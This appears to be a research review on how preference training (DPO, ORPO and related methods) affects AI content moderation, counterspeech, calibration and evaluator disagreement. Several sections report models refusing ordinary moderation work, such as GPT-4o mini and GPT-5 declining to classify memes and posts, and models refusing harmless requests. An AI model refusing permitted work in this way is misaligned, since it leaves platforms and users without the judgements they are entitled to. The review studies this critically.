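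Wadhwa and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies, and the published examples suggest they should have. In one, the hateful message called all Muslims criminals, and the background text quoted Muslims who said that members of ISIS were not true Muslims. The SFT model replied that violence by a small minority does not make all Muslims guilty. The DPO model replied that most members of ISIS are not Muslims. Wadhwa and colleagues prefer the second reply because it uses the background text, but that reply turns a religious judgement into a doubtful factual claim, which a hostile reader could easily attack.

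Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, used more informative pairs. Their system, HiPPrO, writes a reply with a requested strategy, such as asking a question, and a requested emotion. After training it on human-written replies, they marked the human reply as chosen and the model's own reply to the same post as rejected. Both replies now opposed the hateful post, so each pair compared two attempts at the same task.

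Their main method was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \epsilon\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The weight *ε* sets the strength of the preference term. If the model already ranks a pair correctly when training starts, this term is small, unlike the DPO loss, so training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. Kumar and colleagues also tested DPO in place of this term.

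| Measure | No preference training | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with human replies | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Match with the requested strategy | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Match with the requested emotion | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

DPO reduced toxicity by a fifth, made replies match the requested emotion slightly less often, and changed almost nothing else. The effects may be small partly because the researchers trained only about 590,000 of the model's parameters, roughly one in 19,000. Even the reduction in toxicity is modest compared with the alternatives, since GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt had a toxicity score of 0.0007.

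Pairs like these are also based on the assumption that the human reply is always better, and evaluators might not agree. In Jundi and colleagues' comparisons, evaluators chose a model's reply almost as often as a professional's. If they felt the same about counterspeech, nearly half of the pairs with a clear winner would have the wrong output marked as chosen. The assumption was safer for HiPPrO, whose base model was older and weaker than Llama 3, but it gets riskier as models improve.

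Human evaluators judged HiPPrO's replies relevant and appropriate, but they evaluated the finished system, which used ORPO, so their judgments do not show whether preference training helped. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wadhwa and colleagues measured whether their replies affected the people who wrote hateful posts or those who read them.

### Choices that nobody has trained on

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that used DPO to train a model to write moderator replies from evaluators' choices. Some researchers use an LLM as the judge, as *PANDA* (2025) did to create the first dataset of Chinese counterspeech. Others have collected evaluators' choices but used them only to test finished systems.

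*Counter with Evidence!* (2026) tests FIRE, a new system that uses several cooperating models, by having 30 expert annotators rank its replies alongside those of three other systems. The annotators preferred FIRE's replies to those of a Llama model trained with SFT in 86 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the criterion. According to the paper, the SFT model was the strongest of the other three systems, ahead of HiPPrO. Better base models and better evidence may matter more for counterspeech than HiPPrO's preference training, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

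Developers could also base preferences on what happens after a reply. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) describes several ways to adjust a model so that its replies are likely to lead to a desired kind of conversation. In a pair built this way, the chosen reply would be the one that led to the more civil exchange, even if evaluators preferred the other. But a post's author normally receives only one reply, so researchers cannot observe what the rejected reply would have led to. They would have to randomise replies across many similar posts, as Bär and colleagues did, or use a model to predict the outcome.

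A simpler experiment could test whether evaluators' choices help. Researchers could collect choices between replies of similar length to the same posts, then train one copy of a model with SFT on the chosen replies and another with DPO on the pairs. Training a third copy with DPO to prefer human replies over generated ones would show whether the evaluators' choices had added anything. To learn whose preferences to use, researchers could collect one set of choices from observers and another from people whose own posts had been moderated. Jundi and colleagues have already released their annotators' individual choices, which would be enough for a small first attempt.

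## Whether models aligned for chat moderate well

A chatbot that moderates from a policy in its prompt relies partly on its earlier preference training, which used answers to everyday questions. That training might help, because people's choices between answers reflect what they find offensive. It might also hurt, by teaching the model to avoid text that a moderator has to read, quote and explain.

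### How chat training could help or hurt

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so when given a policy and the bicycle post, it may write another post instead of a verdict. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents preference training as a first step towards models that follow a wide range of instructions. A moderation policy is a long instruction with definitions and exceptions, so a model that follows instructions better should apply it more faithfully. But SFT also teaches models to follow instructions, so preference training accounts for only part of the improvement.

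Preference training may also teach a model norms about what offends people, because evaluators tend to reject insulting answers. But these examples concern what a chatbot should write, and recognising a sneer in someone else's writing is a different skill. A model can also please evaluators by avoiding the subject of foreigners altogether.

A model with that habit might refuse to judge a hateful post, or flag a harmless one because of a single word. The 2022 paper also discusses an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some tasks after preference training. Mixing pre-training data back in did not fully prevent it.

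### The same model before and after

A direct test would have one model judge the same posts before and after general preference training. Comparisons between ready-made moderators, like the one with SafePhi, cannot isolate the effect of that training because the models also differ in size, data and purpose. Direct tests of moderation verdicts or calibration are hard to find. Xie and colleagues found that a finished chat model was overconfident, but they did not test the version from before its reinforcement learning. The closest experiments measure what models refuse or write.

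*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares models after SFT and after a further round of DPO. Its figures appear to be the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmless, SFT | Harmless, DPO | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.0 | 31.3 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6 | 17.9 | 92.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6 | 13.8 | 92.4 | 89.4 |
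| ALLaM | 16.5 | 16.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 |

DPO made Llama refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and made the Qwen models refuse fewer of both, so no model improved on both measures. It mostly changed how readily the models refused, without making them consistently better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The training used safety preferences rather than general ones, and refusing a prompt is different from judging someone's post, but a chat model's threshold for flagging posts could shift in a similar way.

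*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that the toxicity of models' own writing rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, with a negligible net change. The paper attributes this to the fact that some of the answers evaluators had chosen were themselves toxic, though usually less so than the rejected ones. General preference data may therefore be a poor guide to what is acceptable. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that preference training did not meaningfully change models' covert biases with any method or dataset tested. If that also holds for moderation, such training would do little to correct a model that judges some groups' posts more harshly.

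### What DPO does to toxic features

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the internal activity of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, before and after training. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly.

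They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that push its writing in the direction the probe had found. Each layer contains 4,096 units that add to the model's internal state *x*:

$$\text{added to } x = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector *v_i* makes certain words more likely, *k_i* determines which states activate the unit, and *m_i* is the strength of the activation. The researchers selected the 128 vectors *v_i* closest to the probe's direction. Many of those they examined made swear words or insults more likely.

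The researchers built 24,576 preference pairs for DPO from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen output was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered towards toxicity with the probe. No evaluator compared the two. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

DPO had hardly changed the toxic vectors, however. It had shifted the internal state *x* so that *x* activated them less. The vectors could still make the model's output toxic, and when the researchers multiplied *k_i* by ten for only seven of them, toxicity returned to 0.458.

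This is reassuring for moderation because it suggests DPO is less likely to erase what a model has learned about toxic language. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 could recognise toxicity after DPO. The probe's 94 percent score came from the original model. Because the probe is a separate classifier, even the original GPT-2 might not have been able to give the same verdicts in words. The researchers also measured the weaker activations while the model was writing, so the measurements do not show how it would respond to an insult in somebody else's post.

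Later work explained the bypass differently. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the effect came from small changes spread across the network, some of which increased toxicity while slightly more reduced it. DPO still barely changed the weights, which also suggests that it leaves the toxic features in place.

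Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested whether new probes could still detect toxicity after DPO. They had Gemma-3-1B, in a version without alignment training, reply to toxic comments. An ordinary text classifier picked the less toxic reply for each preference pair in one run, and ten probes picked it in another. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a probe trained after DPO scores a random toxic reply above a random non-toxic one.

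| Source of preferences | Toxic replies after DPO | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23 percent of the model's replies were toxic. Both versions of DPO reduced toxicity, but after the version that used the text classifier, the remaining toxicity was much harder to detect from the model's internal activity. That version may have blurred the internal distinction between toxic and non-toxic replies, or it may have removed the obvious insults and left only subtle ones. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. They also tested their probes on the model's own replies, so the drop in detectability does not show that the model became worse at judging other people's posts.

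A model may also recognise harm without acting on it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' internal activity. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing that judgement. In their LessWrong summary of the paper, they add that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

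A detector that read the harmfulness signal directly matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A chat model can therefore contain the information a moderator needs even when its written answer is a refusal.

### Refusing to judge memes

Refusals are a particular problem with memes, where a harmless caption can become hateful when paired with a certain picture. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a dataset that requires models to interpret image and text together. They prompted the model to analyze the image, then the text, then both together, and then to give a confidence score and a verdict. The model refused in 144 of the 487 usable responses.

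To find out why the model refused some memes, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the image from each one again without its text and asked for a neutral description. The model refused 72 of the images and described the other 72. The researchers conclude that separate image and text filters each caused half of the original refusals, stopping the model before it could interpret the whole meme.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The researchers never sent the text alone, so some of the 72 refusals they attribute to text may have been reactions to the text and image together. The second prompt also asked for a description instead of a verdict on hate, which could have changed the response. Two of the refused images showed Adolf Hitler and Leonardo DiCaprio. The researchers suspect oversensitive safety training in DiCaprio's case, but a rule against identifying people in photographs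 could also explain that refusal.

When the model did answer, it reportedly flagged 104 harmless memes and missed 12 hateful ones. The published table of verdicts is supposed to leave out the 144 refusals, but it adds up to 487, so some of the 104 false alarms may be refusals that the researchers counted as verdicts.

In a larger test, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked nine models to classify 1,178 posts that combined text and an image. GPT-5 refused to classify 261 of them, or 22 percent. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none. Based on the published counts, GPT-5 refused 33 percent of the hateful posts and 15 percent of the others. A platform that removed every post GPT-5 refused to classify would remove 109 posts that were not hateful.

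In 34 of the refused posts, neither the text nor the image was hateful alone, but the combination was. Filters that checked the text and image separately for hate would probably have let these posts through. GPT-5 may have detected the combined meaning, or it may have reacted to a mention of a protected group.

Sun and colleagues then split the task among a prosecutor, a defender and a judge, all played by GPT-5, and refusals fell to 77. The model could evidently classify many of the posts it had refused. But most of the other models, which had refused nothing before, now refused six posts each. They left refused posts out of their accuracy scores, so a platform could not detect the refusals from those scores alone.

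Models also refuse requests to make hateful text less offensive, which a moderator might do to suggest better wording. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on three English datasets. Mixtral refused 3.7 percent of requests on one dataset and 32.5 percent on HateXplain. The researchers suspect that the models overestimated the harm in HateXplain because it contains many names of social groups.

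None of these studies tested a model before and after preference training. Separate filters, safety training or the wording of the prompt could cause refusals. OpenAI's own models also differ enough that one can infer little from the fact that a model is a chatbot.

### Over-flagging and reclaimed slurs

Over-flagging is harder to notice than a refusal because the model returns a normal-looking verdict. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge relabelled 7,838 machine-written texts that people had labelled. It changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate. The judge might have been too sensitive, or the annotators might have been too lenient.

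Members of a group may use a slur aimed at them with pride or affection, so these reclaimed slurs show whether a model responds to a word or to how it is used. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit by Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang, used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59 percent were reclaimed uses.

The researchers paired four moderation systems with four general-purpose models: Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, WildGuard with WildChat, and OpenAI's moderator with GPT-4o. They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance level. Across all three slurs, the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Neither group was consistently better. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 were almost tied, ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed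 post.

WildGuard's result is partly due to a mismatch between the model and the task. Its developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, and the audit counted a post as derogatory if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request. The annotators also had information that Llama Guard and WildGuard lacked, because the researchers who collected the labels had told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A person without this information might also misread many of the posts.

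The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This improved the scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma improved most. After the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to ShieldGemma flagging fewer posts overall, not to it distinguishing better between the two uses, so it could also miss more real abuse.

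Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderator, both when given the added definitions, were more accurate than a program that labeled every post as reclaimed. The result for OpenAI's moderator is hard to interpret because the paper describes the moderator both as returning only scores and as writing labels with reasons.

The definitions also changed the models' explanations, which commonly repeated phrases from the prompt, such as "low opinion" and "camaraderie", and included fewer observations about particular posts. An explanation can therefore seem to apply the policy even if the model interprets the post no better than before.

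All four general-purpose models in the audit were chat models, so its results do not show what preference training contributed. Such training was not enough to make a model reliable on reclaimed slurs in the audit, and adding moderation training to a chat model did not consistently help.

### Reward models and blunt explanations

A good explanation of a hateful post often has to state the stereotype behind it. For the bicycle post, the explanation has to say that the author portrays families from over the border as thieves. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models, which learn from preferences about chatbot answers, score such explanations fairly.

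The SBIC-Explain dataset contains 370,788 explanations of 30,899 social media posts. The posts came from SBIC, whose annotators had recorded the group each post targeted and the stereotype it implied. Four language models each explained every post three times. The first time, the models saw only the post. The second time, they also saw whether annotators had found it offensive, and the third time they saw the target and stereotype as well.

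Annotators then ranked the three explanations for each of 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the explanation written with more information, and how often two general reward models, ArmoRM and URM, gave it the higher score. HARM is the researchers' own reward model. All figures are percentages.

| Preferred explanation | Annotators, offensive posts | Annotators, other posts | ArmoRM | URM | HARM |
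|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With label, over post only | 48 | 64 | 62 | 58 | 73 |
| With stereotype, over post only | 60 | 63 | 49 | 44 | 87 |
| With stereotype, over label | 59 | 52 | 28 | 23 | 79 |

For offensive posts, annotators preferred the explanation that included the stereotype over the one that gave only the label 59 percent of the time. ArmoRM ranked it higher only 28 percent of the time, and four LLM judges did so 11 percent of the time on average. The judges' comparisons may include ties, since judges that score each explanation on a short scale often give two explanations the same score.

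Offensive wording seems to be part of the reason. ArmoRM's and URM's scores tended to be higher for explanations that other classifiers rated as inoffensive, and sanitised explanations earned 37 percent higher rewards on average. The reward models may also have given some explanations lower scores for naming a stereotype that was not obvious from the post. The study cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the underlying language models, but it tests the scores that developers would use to build preference pairs. If a developer used ArmoRM to choose the better explanation of each hateful post, DPO would often train the moderator to leave out the stereotype.

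HARM corrects this by reweighting the qualities that ArmoRM already scores, such as coherence and complexity. The researchers trained it on the assumption that more information always makes an explanation of an offensive post better. Annotators ranked the three explanations from most to least informative for only 21 percent of offensive posts, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. HARM's 79 percent in the last row therefore measures how well it learned the researchers' assumption, which is much stronger than the annotators' preference. A moderator trained on its scores might bring up stereotypes even where evaluators would prefer a plainer explanation. Vecchi and colleagues suggest using HARM's approach in DPO but have not tried it.

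## When evaluators disagree about what should be removed

People will often disagree about a post like the one about the bicycles. SFT and DPO turn the same divided vote into very different probabilities.

### Six votes to four

Suppose ten evaluators read the bicycle post. Six would remove it, four would keep it, and the dataset records all ten answers. If *p* is the model's probability of "remove", SFT minimises

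$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so SFT aims for a model that is as divided as the evaluators.

For DPO, each answer becomes a preference pair. "Remove" is the chosen output in six pairs and "keep" in the other four. If *ℓ* is the log-odds of "remove" and *ℓ_ref* is the same quantity for the reference model, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -0.6\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) - 0.4\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

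This is the SFT loss with *σ*(*β*(*ℓ* − *ℓ_ref*)) in place of *p*. At the minimum, that expression equals 0.6, but the model's own probability usually does not:

$$\ell^* = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{\beta} = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{0.405}{\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, DPO adds 4.05 to the log-odds of "remove", which raises the model's probability of choosing it from 50 to 98 percent. With beta at 1, the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent. The table shows the results for other votes, also starting from 50 percent.

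| Evaluators who would remove | SFT | DPO, beta 1 | DPO, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

A beta of 1 reproduces the vote only because the model started at 50 percent. If SFT on the same votes has already brought the model to 60 percent, DPO applies those votes a second time and raises it to 69 percent with a beta of 1, or 99 percent with a beta of 0.1.

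*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves the general result for any number of outputs. The result describes the optimum, which real training may not reach, and does not account for how training on one output changes the probabilities of similar ones. It also requires votes on both sides, so it does not apply if the dataset keeps only the majority's verdict.

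A platform can still recover the 60 percent from the DPO model if it also runs the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats *σ*(*β*(*ℓ* − *ℓ_ref*)) as a soft preference score, which is 0.6 for the bicycle post at the optimum. IPO exaggerates the vote less than DPO because its optimum moves the log-odds in proportion to the majority's lead. With beta at 0.1, IPO would take the undecided model to 73 percent.

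### Which posts reach a person

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets out a simple way to decide what to do with a post that has probability *p* of being bad. Keeping it has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from leaving up a bad post. Removing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from removing a good one. Sending it to a person has a fixed loss.

Suppose a wrongful removal carries a penalty of 3, a missed violation 1 and a human review 0.5. At 60 percent, the expected penalty is 0.6 for keeping the bicycle post and 1.2 for removing it, so review has the lowest penalty. At 98 percent, the expected penalty for removal appears to be about 0.05, so the DPO model would remove the post automatically, even though the evaluators still disagree as much as before.

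A fixed threshold has the same problem. If a platform sends human reviewers every post with a removal probability between 20 and 80 percent, the SFT model will refer posts that 20 to 80 percent of evaluators would remove, while the DPO model with beta at 0.1 will refer only those that 47 to 53 percent would remove.

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant, can correct much of this. Dividing by ten would bring the 98 percent back to 60. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), it lowered calibration error for every moderator tested without changing any verdict. But it doesn't change the order of the posts, and that order determines which ones people review first.

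Further training can help too. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference collapse" for a model favouring an output more strongly than people do. They reduced calibration error from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent by fine-tuning models after preference training, though they measured this on multiple-choice questions.

A confidence score may also be only weakly related to how much people disagree. Yadav tested a commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled by several people. The model returns probabilities instead of text. When it gave a 97 percent probability that a comment was toxic, only 49 percent of labellers on average had called it toxic. Its confidence predicted which comments were in the most disputed quarter no better than chance. Yadav does not name the product, so it is unclear whether preference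 training contributed to these results.

### ModelCitizens: targets and outsiders

The ten evaluators in the example all count equally, but some of them might belong to the group that the post insults. In the dataset paper *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared the judgements of targeted groups with those of outsiders. They trained their models with SFT on labels, not on preference pairs, so their results are relevant to whose judgement to use but don't show whether DPO helps.

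The researchers used 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. For each statement, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated how toxic it would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts in the finished dataset, which also includes versions with added context.

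Outsiders more often saw harm where the group saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that the group recognised. A platform that relied on outsiders would therefore be too strict with posts about some groups and too lenient with posts about others.

Group membership does not explain all of the 27.5 percent. Agreement within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30 to 0.47). By a rough calculation, two random sets of three people would therefore also disagree on more than a fifth of posts. The ratings of the two sides did differ significantly, but individual differences may account for most of the conflicting verdicts.

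The study tested the effect of context by having GPT-4o write conversations around the statements, some hostile and some harmless. Context reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. It also made posts about Muslims, Black people and women more likely to count as toxic, and posts about the other groups less likely. The verdict on the bicycle post could also change if the previous comment reported a real theft or demanded that the families leave.

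The researchers then fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different labels for the same posts. They scored each version against the targeted groups' labels on 669 test posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Outsiders | 72.3 |
| Majority of both sides | 74.9 |
| Targeted groups | 75.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of post, regardless of who labelled it, since even the outsiders' labels added 8 points. The targeted groups' labels added another 2.9 points, or about 19 test posts, but beat the majority vote by only two posts. The choice of test labels also favoured the model trained on the groups' own judgements.

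OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, was 69.7 percent accurate without this training. On F1, however, the fine-tuned Llama led by only 71.8 to 71.2. Its advantage was clearer on posts with context, where it was 74.5 percent accurate, compared with 65.2 percent for o4-mini.

### Majority votes and separate models

ModelCitizens suggests that a majority vote loses little if half the voters come from the targeted group. Most datasets aren't balanced this way, and a majority of a few people can be arbitrary. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The experts disagreed on about half of them, so the "expert majority" for those items depended on the tie-breaking rule.

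When there are more than two possible verdicts, DPO can also favour a compromise that few people want. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO preferred medium-length summaries that no group of users strongly favoured. A moderator that can answer "controversial" might similarly choose it because it is everyone's second choice. The same paper shows that DPO's ranking of two outputs can change when a third output appears more often in the data.

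A platform could instead train a separate model for each group of evaluators. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, using 348 people's labels for 3,260 English tweets. They sorted the people into three groups by their labelling habits, mainly how often they called a tweet sexist, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 mini for each group. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each group and its model called sexist.

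| | Lenient group | Middle group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.5 | 43.8 | 63.5 |
| Model after SFT | 21.4 | 43.3 | 64.6 |
| Model after SFT and DPO | 1.5 | 39.5 | 95.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduced the groups' habits almost exactly, while DPO exaggerated those of the lenient and strict groups. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the exaggeration only a little. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute it to training each model only on its own group's preferences.

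This looks like the 60-to-40 example, but the cause may be different. The DPO pairs came only from tweets the groups disagreed on. The lenient group would mostly have answered "not sexist" on those tweets, so its model could fit the data by nearly always giving that answer. When the researchers added pairs from tweets the groups agreed on, the lenient model's rate returned to 22.8 percent and the strict model's to 55.0 percent. They did not report SFT on the disputed tweets alone, which would have shown whether the choice of tweets was enough to cause the problem.

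Even this repaired version of DPO scored only slightly higher than SFT, 84.8 against 84.2, on a measure that combines agreement with each group and agreement with the overall majority. Describing each group in a prompt, without any training, scored 65.8.

Choosing the groups is harder than training the models. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between labelling habits and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. A platform that built one model for men and another for women might therefore miss the real division of opinion. ModelCitizens found differences between identity groups, but it asked people about posts aimed at their own group.

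### Predicting how opinion divides

A single model could also predict that six in ten people would remove the bicycle post, and leave the platform to decide what to do. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted from the text how much people's ratings of offensive language would vary. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual variation, but they often underestimated disagreement on posts where people took opposite sides, which are the posts a platform would most want to refer to human reviewers.

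Yadav got a better signal from the commercial model by asking narrower questions, such as whether a comment contained a threat or an insult. The average uncertainty across six answers identified disputed comments fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.46 for the model's ordinary confidence. But ordinary confidence was better at identifying automatic decisions likely to be serious mistakes, so a platform may need both signals. The extra questions did not help specialised toxicity classifiers, whose confidence already reflected disagreement.

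Another option is to run several models, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide people.

Some preference methods try to represent the whole spread of opinion. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained models to state an opinion and then write a response that supports it. Their method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), has the loss

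$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(b\mid x) + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c, y_r \mid x, b)$$

Here *b* is the opinion and *p\** is the real distribution of opinions in the group. The first two terms teach the model how common each opinion is. The DPO term compares responses only while holding the opinion fixed, so people with opposite views no longer give conflicting training signals for the same output.

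The researchers used survey questions on global issues. The table gives the distance between the real spread of opinion and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A distance of zero means the two are identical.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the models much less representative than SFT did, while GDPO made them more representative. GDPO's improvement comes mostly from its first two terms, which are a form of supervised training. When Yao and colleagues used the DPO term alone, it did not bring the model closer to the real spread of opinion. This suggests training a moderator on labels to learn how opinion is divided, and using DPO only for its explanations of each view. None of these studies has tested that combination on moderation.

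### One policy or many communities

A written policy may seem to make all this unnecessary, because evaluators would only have to say whether the bicycle post breaks the rule, not whether they would remove it. Users can read the rule in advance, and the same post should get the same verdict on every town's page. A policy can also protect newcomers from a local majority that sees nothing wrong with insulting them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that a platform that puts its policy in the prompt can change the rules without retraining the model.

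But people also disagree about what a rule means. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions by moderators of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case where moderators had made conflicting decisions. Nearly half of those actions were in cases that involved a bot, often a crude word filter. One bot removed a harmless comment for containing the word "europoor", which a person could see was a joke.

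The researchers gave language models each community's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed. On cases that divided human moderators, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Newer models might do better, but moderators also use information that is not in the comment, such as the commenter's earlier behaviour.

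More detailed instructions do not reliably improve moderation. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) found that adding definitions of hate speech changed up to 28 percent of some models' verdicts without consistently improving them. *PAM* (2025) trained moderation filters from written policies, and the filters generally agreed well with human ratings. Agreement was lowest on cultural alignment, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

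The case for community judgement is strongest where a decision depends on local knowledge, as with reclaimed slurs or a joke between neighbours. It is weaker where the people affected are a minority in the community. On the town's page, long-standing residents could easily outvote the new families. A platform could write one policy against demeaning people for their origins and use labels from the groups concerned to show what counts as demeaning, but it would still have to decide who speaks for those groups.

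### Moderators' own comparisons

Searches of papers published since 2025 found no study that trained a moderation model's verdicts on comparisons made by evaluators or working moderators. The closest example from a platform is *VLM as Policy* (2025), which describes a model that moderates short videos. Its developers used DPO but built the preference pairs by checking the model's answers against reference answers.

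Part of the reason may be that a moderator's preference for "remove" over "keep" gives the same information as a label on the post. Comparisons would add information if moderators instead chose between two explanations or said which of two posts was worse.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* did collect comparisons of this richer kind, but only for evaluation. Evaluators compared two models that had applied the same policy from the social network Bluesky and reached different decisions. They chose the better decision and, separately, the model that had better supported its decision with the policy. The evaluators' agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support. Training with DPO on such choices would therefore need several evaluators per item and a record of each person's answer.
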